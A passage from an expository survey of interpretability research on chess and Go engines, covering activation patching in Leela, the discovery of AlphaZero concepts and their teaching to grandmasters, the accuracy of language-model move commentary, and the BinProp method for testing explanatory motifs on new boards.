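Lin and colleagues examine a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers found features that represent a white bishop's control of h7. When they strongly suppressed these features, the probability of the checkmate fell to 0.7%. They also copied a feature for "a black rook defends this square" onto h7, and the probability fell to 9.3%. A chess player would recognise these reasons, since the queen needs the bishop's support and the mate would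 fail if the rook could recapture.

They also found that White's own pawn on g2 made the network less likely to choose the checkmate. Removing the feature that registers this pawn raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%. This finding reveals a mistake in the network, but it is useless as chess advice because the queen gives mate whether or not there is a pawn on g2.

Explaining why an engine chose a move is therefore different from explaining why the move is good. Filan's challenge was mainly to explain the engine's choice, and tracing is the most direct progress towards that. A learner needs to know why the move is good. Knowing that L12H12 carries information from h4 to g6 doesn't help a player see that the rook will give mate on h4, and a player can see the mate without knowing about the head. Likewise, the student in the earlier ladder example could work out a correct rule about cuts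 without knowing anything about channels.

These methods don't always reveal more than a student could find without looking inside the network. Lin and colleagues also took the g2 pawn off the board, and the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%, almost the same as when they removed the feature. Anyone with access to the policy could have run that test. Tracing also shows the intermediate steps, which matter to someone who wants to repair the network.

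For learners, the more promising use of patching is to check other people's explanations of the engine's moves. If a commentator says that a move works because of the bishop on d3, patching can test whether the engine's choice depended on that bishop. Such checks would make explanations more faithful to the engine, though someone would still have to write them in terms a player can use. Lin and colleagues hope that people will learn from the network's internal features, but neither they nor the other researchers discussed here gave their findings to one group of players and compared its results with another group's.

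Knowing the engine's tendencies can still help someone use it better. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy ranks a winning sacrifice too low, but Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers the move if it searches for long enough. If a brief search rates a sacrifice as mediocre, a player therefore has good reason to let the engine run longer before rejecting it.

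## Discovering new concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

The researchers who probed AlphaZero could find only concepts that someone had already defined, and those who traced Leela's network did not test whether their findings helped anyone play better. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that no player had described, then gave four of the world's best players examples of them to study. *PNAS* published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in March 2025.

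Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge of chess and M for the machine's knowledge. Probes explore the overlap between the two, but the team looked for M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example.

A concept here means a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. In the network, a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, represents the concept. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present, as with a linear probe, but the only labels are AlphaZero's own preferences between lines of play. The method misses any concept that a weighted sum can't detect.

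### From a preferred line to a vector

A plan takes several moves, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in sequences of positions. They assumed that AlphaZero's plans have reasons, and that plans in similar positions tend to have similar reasons.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's own games and kept the positions where the policies of two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, ranked different moves first. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The network probably learned the concept behind the stronger version's choice late in training, so the concept is less likely to be elementary.

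From each position they ran AlphaZero's search and took two lines from the tree: the one it rated best, and another with a lower value or fewer visits. They skipped pairs with nearly equal numbers, because the preference might then be arbitrary. They recorded the activations at every position along both lines and solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list for the rejected line, and T is the last step. ‖v‖₁ measures the total size of the weights, as in the probe's penalty. The solution is the set of weights with the smallest total size that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The inequality reverses if the plan's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece. If the concept matters only for the side carrying out the plan,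 only every second position counts. The problem is convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best locally.

Read literally, the formula has a useless solution, v = 0, which satisfies every inequality and is as small as possible. A working version needs to require the preferred line to score higher by some margin, such as 1. Suppose the layer has only three activations, and the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 3, −1) at the first step and (2, −1, 4) at the second. The first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so v = (0.5, 0, 0) is enough. The other two are each lower in the preferred line at one step, and both get a weight of zero.

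A real layer can have 16,384 activations, and a single pair of lines leaves an enormous choice of vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that follow the preferred line for j moves before they branch off:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

The researchers generally set T̃ to T − 5, so that even the last rejected line to branch off runs for several moves. If the preferred line is ten moves long, this gives at most about 50 inequalities for 16,384 weights. Some vector will almost always satisfy so few inequalities, even when nothing behind AlphaZero's preference would apply in any other position, so a vector that satisfies them is only a candidate concept.

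To decide where in the network to look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through it, and counted the independent directions that the activations covered, a number called the rank. In layer 19, the last of the main layers, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the policy layer, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw input had almost the same rank for both (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's positions were not simply more varied to begin with. The researchers take the difference in the two layers as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, and they searched both layers.

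Ranks probably deserve little weight, because a rank counts every independent direction, however faint, whether or not it means anything in chess. A network that learned from its own games may also respond to those games in more varied ways than to games played by people.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter removes vectors that don't help in new positions. For each vector, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. They call these positions prototypes. They then used the full network as the teacher and an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as the student. The student had to play chess competently but not have learned the concept, so they picked the latest checkpoint that chose the teacher's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

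The student trained on a random share of the prototypes by making this quantity small:

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's move probabilities in position x are from the teacher's. The researchers then counted how often the two networks chose the same move in the remaining prototypes. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

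Students improved much more when trained on a concept's prototypes than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on that concept's test positions as checkpoints trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This comparison somewhat overstates the prototypes' advantage, because those checkpoints were also learning everything else about chess.

Training on the prototypes also gave better results on random test positions than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit was therefore general, and a concept's prototypes seem to be good lessons in chess regardless of what they have in common. Some of the benefit in the human study could have been general too.

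The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter compared the survivors with human play. From the activations on human games, Schut and colleagues extracted a basis, a set of directions that can be added together in different proportions to rebuild other vectors. They extracted another basis from AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as they could from k directions of each basis and compared the errors:

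novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The uʰ are directions from human games, the uᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the proportions that give the closest fit. If the error is 0.50 with the human basis and 0.45 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.05. A vector passed if its score was positive for every k tested, and 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter failed. At these rates, 24 out of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

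A concept needs only a small positive score to count as novel, so "novel" means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. Grandmasters might understand a type of move well but avoid it because it is too risky to play against the clock. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical measure partly because describing a new idea in words always makes it sound like an old one.

### Four grandmasters

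The student network shared its teacher's design, so its success was weak evidence that people could learn the same things. Schut and colleagues then worked with four players who had all held a world championship title of some kind, because they expected only people at the limits of human chess knowledge to be able to follow ideas just beyond it. The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*.

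In phase 1, each grandmaster chose a move in each of a set of prototype positions, four for each concept. In phase 2, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In phase 3, they chose moves in new positions from the same concepts. Positions were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3. The players also wrote down their thoughts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

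Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in phase 2. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
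| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The 2025 version gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would be correct for 7 out of 16. Across the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The grandmasters liked the puzzles but found them hard. They called ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as new or unnatural. One said that a position was very complicated and that it was not easy to understand what to do. After seeing the solution, one said that the idea was hard to spot.

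### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the published puzzles comes from the opening, with White about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster chose to develop the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5 (9.Bg5). If Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, it retreats to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that the pawn is on h6.

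Schut and colleagues give a line of play to show why the pawn matters. After the bishop's retreat Black castles, White's knight captures Black's on d4, and a black pawn recaptures. The line then continues (N is a knight, B a bishop, Q a queen and x a capture):

12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

On move 12, White's queen takes a pawn. Black's knight then moves to g4, opening an attack on the queen by the bishop behind the knight. White takes the knight and lets Black capture the queen, where most players would look for a safe square for her. White gets a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth about seven pawns by the usual count, for a queen worth nine.

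The sacrifice leaves White better when Black's pawn is on h6, because the black king is vulnerable, but it loses when the pawn is still on h7. A student can make this kind of comparison with any engine. Moving one pawn by one square isolates the reason, as moving the ladder breaker did in the earlier Go example. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* adds a second possible reason. After the immediate 9.Be3, Black can trade knights, move the other knight to h5 and get a good position by pushing the f-pawn. That push is less effective when the h-pawn has already moved.

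In another puzzle for this concept, taken from a middlegame, AlphaZero plays the quiet 21.Qd2, and in one line it later sacrifices the b-pawn in front of its own king on b1. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and afterwards explained that the queen on d2 stops a knight from coming to e4, protects f4 and is better placed if White later pushes the b-pawn, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3.

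### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

An improvement from 25% to 47% is large for players of this level, and they can't have memorised the answers, because the positions in phase 3 were new. The first player's rise from zero may be partly luck, since someone who scores unusually badly tends to do better next time, but that wouldn't explain why the whole group improved.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain might still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. A cruder test uses only the direction of the ten changes. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight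 or more would be rises about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual threshold of 5%. The 13 results are also not independent, because one player having a good day would raise three or four of them together.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and call the result only a proof of concept, and their abstract describes the human study as preliminary. They also list other things that might have affected the scores, such as players overthinking and some puzzles being harder than others. Splitting the puzzles at random prevents anyone from deliberately putting the easy ones in phase 3, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily turn out easier by chance.

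The study also had no control group, which a bigger sample would not fix. Every player studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the concepts assigned to them, and the study compares their results only with their own earlier ones. They might have improved as much by studying AlphaZero's best moves in unrelated positions. The experiment with student networks included this comparison and found that part of the gain was not specific to the concept being taught.

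Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that phase 2 may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves of any kind. They reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so they are arguably less open to priming than weaker players. This is a reasonable reply about general alertness, but the players could still have learned something about this particular test. The concepts came from positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred another move, so the natural-looking choice was probably wrong unusually often. A grandmaster who noticed this after a dozen solutions could have scored better simply by distrusting the first move that came to mind.

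Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so a control would have been fairly easy to add. Each could also have solved puzzles on another grandmaster's concepts before and after the study phase, without seeing the solutions. Equal improvement on both sets would suggest priming or practice. Improvement only on the studied concepts would be good evidence that the grandmasters had learned something specific to those concepts. This control would require no more grandmasters, but it would take more of their time, which was already the main constraint.

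*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* instead questions the scores from phase 1. Its author thinks that players often know a concept and see it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something in the variations, or because weighing several ideas against each other is harder than finding them. Any grandmaster knows that a bishop can be used to provoke a weakness, as in the first puzzle, but few would find the queen sacrifice that makes the idea work there. On this view, the players' mistakes show that they calculate less well than AlphaZero, and M − H may contain fewer new concepts than the study suggests.

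This objection seems strong for the published examples, but it can't by itself explain the improvement, since nobody's calculation gets much better from looking through a dozen solutions. It could still be consistent with the improvement if the players learned where to focus their effort. A player who has seen AlphaZero give up a queen for long-term advantage may calculate similar lines one move further. That would be useful and possibly specific to the concept, though more modest than learning an idea that had been missing from human chess.

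Every test position also came from a concept that the player had just studied. In a real game, nothing signals that a concept is relevant, and a player who applies it where it doesn't belong will lose points. The study measured only puzzle answers, not play in games, and it had no later test, so the improvement may have faded within weeks. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in concluding that grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero in such positions.

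Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero trains to play optimally, while people play against opponents with limited strength, time and energy. A queen sacrifice that requires a dozen exact follow-up moves may be the best continuation for AlphaZero but a poor practical choice for a person.

### Concepts without names

Schut and colleagues chose to teach the grandmasters with examples because chess coaches often teach with themed puzzles, and because a written explanation might have misdescribed what the vector stands for. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly what the players were meant to learn.

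Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the concept behind the two puzzles above as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the player's own pieces. This description would fit a great many good moves, and a player could hardly use it to choose between two candidate moves. The researchers admit that it may not be immediately clear what the examples have in common.

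They describe a concept from another puzzle as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In that position, White's queen and rooks are attacking Black's weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

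The researchers also graphed how the new vectors relate to named concepts. The concept with the bishop and the b-pawn has positive links with recapturing and with White's space, and a negative link from space. They suggest that the link with White's space is positive because the plan increases that space, and that the link from space is negative because the plan is easier when White has little space to start with. Both suggestions are plausible, but if a link of either sign can support the description, the graph does little to test it.

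Without a stated definition, two players can't easily argue about whether a position is an example of the concept, and a coach can't correct someone who has drawn the wrong lesson from the puzzles. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's method has the opposite problem, because the student gets a rule in words but can't be sure that the network contains anything like it. Schut and colleagues propose letting future participants try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player who could have tried 9.Be3 and the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7 would have had a good chance of working out the reason without help.

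Other researchers can repeat only part of the work. The positions from the human study are public, so anyone could give them to a new group of players, this time with a control. But the players' individual answers are private, and AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind, so finding the concepts again would require another engine. Lomasov and colleagues, who tested a chess transformer on shuffled starting positions, note that the analysis covered only standard chess. Chess960 would make a good test, because a general idea about provoking weaknesses should still apply there, while a pattern from one opening probably wouldn't.

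*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of preferred and rejected lines. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, to separate features relevant to the better line from those relevant to the worse one. Someone still has to interpret these features. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, avoid that step by using language models to put the motif into words and then measuring how well it generalises to new positions.

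## Putting an engine's preferences into words

Anyone can paste a chess game into a chatbot and get a confident paragraph about each move. The chatbot's language model has learned from a vast amount of text, including chess books, so it can write what a commentator would typically write about a knight near the enemy king without working out whether the knight attacks anything. The paragraph may therefore read well without explaining why the move is good or bad.

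In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such commentary is false. They had language models explain 325 moves to an intermediate player, split each explanation into small claims, and checked them using a language model equipped with Stockfish and other chess tools. According to one explanation, a queen on e4 stood in the centre, attacked the bishop on b4 and could invade along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

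OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable claims wrong. It was also poor at telling good moves from bad. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but judging from its score, only five of those were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six bad ones.

When GPT-5.4 could use the chess tools itself, its error rate fell to 9.2% and it caught all 41 bad moves. But it still mentioned only 44% of the ideas that expert annotators considered important, the same as before. Some other models improved on this measure, but none got past 61%. A commentary can therefore be accurate about the position and still fail to explain the point of the move.

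Fluency also misleads automatic judges. In 264 of the commentaries, at least half of the checkable claims were false. An earlier evaluation method, which uses a language model to score commentaries out of five, gave about 40% of these at least 4 for relevance.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a chess-playing language model produced almost the same justification for two unrelated positions. Both justifications described the position as checkmate and attributed "perpetual check" to a white rook, although perpetual check leads to a draw. Neither position is checkmate, and in the second Black is not in check.

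### Automatic commentary up to 2025

Researchers had worked on automatic commentary for years before this. In 2018, Jhamtani and colleagues trained a program on move-by-move comments from an online forum. A program trained this way learns what people tend to write after a given kind of move, whether or not it is true of the position. Zang and colleagues added a neural chess engine in 2019. In 2022, Lee and colleagues generated comments from an engine's suggested continuations and its evaluation of the move.

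Other programs start from a fixed list of ideas. In *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, Banaee and Lowry (2025) describe one such program, DecodeChess, which turns engine evaluations into threats, plans and tactical motifs. Their own program scores each position on seven scales, such as material, mobility and pressure, and they define three strategies by hand as regions of that space. The program recognises a king attack when a game moves into the corresponding region and stays there for several moves. Its results matched expert annotations in two famous games, which are too few to show how often it would be wrong.

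In 2025, Jaechang Kim and colleagues combined the list of ideas with a language model. Their method, concept-guided commentary, uses probes to look for 21 concepts in Leela's network, ranks them for a given move, and gives the top five to the language model to write about. This ties the text more closely to the engine, although a probe can detect a concept that did not influence the engine's choice.

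A commentator also has to decide which moves deserve a comment. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), one system wrote more whenever the engine's evaluation changed more. It wrote at length about shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, but overlooked sacrifices and quiet winning moves. A good sacrifice may barely change the evaluation, because the previous evaluation already accounted for it.

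### Language models that explain their own moves

The language models in all these programs comment on moves that someone else has chosen, but more recent models also choose the move. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LoGos to play Go and explain its moves in words. They first trained it on 10 million positions analysed by KataGo, 100,000 human comments, and examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. They then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating the win rate accurately, but the reward did not depend on whether its explanations were true.

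Strong amateur players judged 226 of its answers. The move was right in 218, but for those moves the explanation was correct in only 121 cases, ambiguous in 60 and wrong in 37. An ambiguous explanation might be that a move is good for "establishing strong positional influence", which is hard to dispute in the opening and tells the reader very little. The judges also accepted the explanations for four of the eight wrong moves.

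Go has more than 600 technical terms, and LoGos also misused some of them. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a further-trained version on atari, the threat to capture stones on the next move, and sente, the initiative. When the researchers changed the stones nearby, the model didn't reliably change its answer about whether the term still applied. It did worse with larger groups of stones.

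In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave a small language model direct access to Leela's activations. They trained it to answer factual questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square, and then to write explanations. To improve the explanations, they had the model propose three moves and explain the position after each one. Another language model combined the three texts into an explanation of the original position. They then trained the small model only on the combined explanations whose line of play held up against Stockfish.

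After seven rounds, the model, called QUEEN, had an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Its explanations improved less. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model that acted as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and gave its own 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues think that false claims about motifs can pass from one round of training to the next, because the filter checks only the moves.

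Their results also show that fluency reveals little about chess ability. They tested C1, a small model from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) that was trained to explain chess solutions. It scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency but lost all 32 of its test games. QUEEN, the strongest player in the comparison, had the lowest fluency score.

### Testing a reason on new boards

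Checking each claim against the board catches false reasons, but it doesn't catch true statements that have nothing to do with why the move is good. Press and Golubev test for such irrelevant statements by checking whether the stated feature also separates good positions from bad ones on boards the explainer hasn't seen. The feature, or motif, must be a short program that returns true or false for any position.

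They sampled 100 starting positions from master games. In each, Stockfish's best move gives an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, and the alternative is at least 0.75 pawns worse. They left out forced mates, where the engine's line already explains the move. Because a move's benefits may appear only later, they had Stockfish continue the game in several plausible ways and collected three groups of boards:

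- 12 positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage.
- 12 negatives, which follow the weaker alternative.
- 8 nearby negatives, which start with the best move but lose the advantage through a weaker move later on.

All the boards are quiet, meaning that neither king is in check and there is no obvious way to win material at once. The explainer sees four positives and four negatives. Press and Golubev then test its motif on the remaining eight of each and on the eight nearby negatives, which it never sees. The score is

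G = min(a₊, a₋, a₀)

where a₊ is the share of positives on which the motif is true, and a₋ and a₀ are the shares of negatives and nearby negatives on which it is false.

In one of their examples, the best move is the pawn capture cxd4 and the alternative is the queen capture Qxb5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true on the positives and false on the negatives. But the pawn is also on d6 in a nearby negative, where the advantage has gone, so the pawn can't be what makes the position good. Suppose the motif classifies every positive and negative correctly but is true on seven of the eight nearby negatives, where it should be false. Its accuracies on the three groups are then 100%, 100% and 12.5%, and it scores 12.5%. Averaging them would give 71%.

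### How BinProp collects motifs

Press and Golubev also built BinProp (short for "binary properties"), a method for finding better motifs. It has the language model build a collection of general motifs before explaining any particular move, and it doesn't train the model.

The motifs have to pass tests on 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. In half of them, the player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half behind by the same amount. BinProp repeats these steps 100 times:

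1. The language model proposes a motif and writes the program for it.
2. BinProp measures its separation, Δ = P(true | winning) − P(true | losing). "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. A motif needs a Δ of more than one point.
3. BinProp measures overlap. Among the winning positions where the new motif is true, it finds the share in which an existing motif is also true. If this is over 70%, BinProp rejects the new motif unless its Δ is larger, in which case it replaces the old one.
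4. The language model receives the result, with examples of positions where a rejected motif failed, and tries again.

One proposed motif was whether a player had an advantage in pieces other than pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was ahead in material in all of them. Its Δ was 9.7 points, far below the 56 for material, so BinProp rejected it as a weaker version of the material motif already in the collection.

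To explain a particular move, BinProp tests each motif in the collection on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives on which it is true or the share of negatives on which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and returns the top three. A language model then puts them into words, and a program checks the model's statements about piece locations and material against the board.

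### Results in chess and other games

Press and Golubev tested eight language models, first by asking directly for three motifs and then with BinProp. They repeated the experiment in Go, shogi and draughts (8×8, also known as American checkers). The table gives the average score for direct prompting, followed by the score with BinProp.

| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
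| Fable 5 | 0.031 → 0.296 | 0.159 → 0.314 | 0.355 → 0.241 | 0.269 → 0.327 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 → 0.291 | 0.190 → 0.301 | 0.425 → 0.483 | 0.300 → 0.327 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 → 0.254 | 0.181 → 0.303 | 0.371 → 0.497 | 0.297 → 0.313 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 → 0.233 | 0.141 → 0.299 | 0.359 → 0.506 | 0.231 → 0.336 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 → 0.216 | 0.141 → 0.274 | 0.415 → 0.528 | 0.253 → 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 → 0.214 | 0.051 → 0.149 | 0.130 → 0.352 | 0.086 → 0.293 |
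| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 → 0.205 | 0.245 → 0.300 | 0.393 → 0.502 | 0.275 → 0.329 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 → 0.174 | 0.109 → 0.264 | 0.378 → 0.401 | 0.204 → 0.233 |

BinProp raised the score in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Anthropic's model Fable 5, whose score fell in draughts. In chess, Fable 5 had the lowest score when asked directly and the highest with BinProp. One of its direct answers was that White had a queen on d1 and Black had one on a5. This was true of all eight boards the model had seen, but also of every nearby negative, so the answer scored zero.

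The scores are still low. Tossing a coin for every board would average about 0.35, because the worst of three sets of eight tosses usually has two to four correct. No model reached that in chess, Go or shogi, even with BinProp. The comparison is imperfect because the boards in a group resemble each other, so an irrelevant motif will often be wrong on a whole group and score zero. Even so, an average of 0.296 means that a motif was typically right on only two or three of the eight boards in its worst group.

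Further tests suggest that much of the gain comes from checking motifs, and less from the details of the loop. In shorter runs, Press and Golubev had the four strongest models propose each motif without seeing earlier attempts or feedback, and three of them scored higher that way. Ranking motifs for a particular move by Δ × fit did no better than choosing at random among those that fitted the shown boards at least half the time. Selecting by Δ alone, which ignores fit, lowered Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%, presumably because "ahead in material" separates positions well in general but explains few moves between players with equal material.

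Fable 5 scored only 0.051 in chess with Kim and colleagues' concept-guided commentary. In one position, the commentary pointed to a knight in the centre, while BinProp combined the material balance, king safety and attacking pressure. A method that writes a plan from a small tree of engine lines scored 0.028 at best. These comparisons favour BinProp, because the other two methods produce ordinary prose, which a language model had to turn into true-or-false rules before scoring, and a sensible plan could lose most of its content in that conversion.

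In Go, BinProp found ideas that players would recognise. One motif, from GPT-5.6 Sol, compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. Another, from Kimi-K3, estimates territory from how densely each side's stones occupy an area. Both apply to any board, unlike Qwen3.5's direct answer, which required three black stones on one particular stretch of the grid. Players might still find the two motifs too crude to be useful.

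### Checks against chess masters and Stockfish

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters (two ranks below grandmaster), compared the explanations. Each question showed them two positions and two explanations by the same language model, one written with BinProp and one without. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger than the other, without knowing which was which.

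The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 judgements. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Each player answered many questions and several players answered the same ones, so the data contain less information than 232 independent judgements, which would have given an interval of roughly 54% to 66%.

The preference for BinProp rose to 74.6% on questions where all the players agreed. Press and Golubev take this as a sign that their score tracks what masters value. But the figure comes from only 71 judgements, and its interval is even wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%. Two masters answering the same question chose the same explanation only 63% of the time.

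Press and Golubev also tested whether motifs with higher scores contain more knowledge of chess. They drew sets of ten motifs and turned each set into a simple evaluation:

v = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀

Each f is 1 if its motif is true and 0 if it isn't. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to Stockfish's evaluations of the 200,000 positions. They then applied the formula to pairs of continuations from the same position, one after Stockfish's best move and one after a weaker move, and counted how often the formula gave the first a higher value. Sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

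This is better evidence than the human study, though the two measures are bound to be related, because a motif scores higher on both if it is true after Stockfish's preferred move and false after another. The test also gives the formula the later positions, so it doesn't show that a player who knew the motifs would find the move.

A learner choosing a move faces that difficulty. The test boards lie 8 to 26 moves (counting each side's moves separately) after the start. "Your opponent's pieces will be stuck defending" may be true on those boards, but a player who can't see that far ahead can't use it to choose between two moves now. The stuck pieces may also be a symptom of the advantage rather than its cause. The nearby negatives show that a motif tends to disappear along with the advantage, but not that the advantage depends on the motif. To test that, someone would have to change only the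 motif, as in the ladder example.

The wording adds another problem, because the score measures the program, not the sentence the player reads. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 chess motifs combine several ideas. One of them is true if the player can win material, attack a weak pawn, safely advance a passed pawn, trap a piece or attack the king, as long as the player's own pieces are safe. The sentence describes only what made the motif true in the current position, so a player might read that the point is pressure on a weak pawn, even though the score covers all the other cases too. Opus 5 scored almost as well with motifs that mostly cover one idea each, so its collection is probably more useful for teaching.

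### Whether the engine's own reasons matter

Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp doesn't examine Stockfish's network or search tree, so a motif could score 100% even if Stockfish computed nothing like it. Such a motif would be a true and useful explanation, but not faithful to the engine's reasoning.

Often it makes no difference to a learner whether an explanation matches how the engine reached its evaluation. Anyone can play out the failing ladder in the earlier Go example and confirm that Black has to connect, without knowing how KataGo evaluated the move. If some of an engine's evaluations really are sums of thousands of tiny features, nobody could use a faithful explanation of them, so the best a teacher can offer is a different explanation that is true of the position and useful.

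An explanation of a move has to include the main reason that move is good. Suppose a move keeps both bishops and also prevents a knight fork that would win a rook. Having two bishops is a real advantage, and a rule about it would do well in tests. But a student who hears only about the bishops may keep them in the next game and lose a rook to a similar fork. The teacher left out the main reason for the move, which was preventing the fork, and describing the engine's calculation wouldn't necessarily have fixed that omission.

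Faithfulness matters more when the engine may be wrong. Without search, Leela's network ranked a pawn capture above an immediate checkmate, partly because of a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the mate. A language model asked to explain this ranking could easily write something plausible about the centre that hid the mistake, even if every statement in it were true. A faithful explanation would mention the g2 pawn, which would make a player suspicious.

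It also matters to anyone who wants to predict what the engine will do elsewhere, as Filan did. Lin and colleagues come closer by reading reasons from inside Leela's network. In one position, only a knight move to e5 keeps White's advantage. The features behind the network's choice suggest that the move opens a file for a rook, prepares a queen check on f7 and helps a bishop reach g2. These are ordinary chess reasons, and researchers can test them by suppressing the features, as in the checkmate example.

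Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN's explanations are unfaithful because it copies Leela's preferred move and then invents a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose Leela's first choice only 46.2% of the time, so it doesn't simply copy Leela. But its explanations could still be unfaithful if it chooses its own move in some way that the text doesn't describe and then invents a reason.

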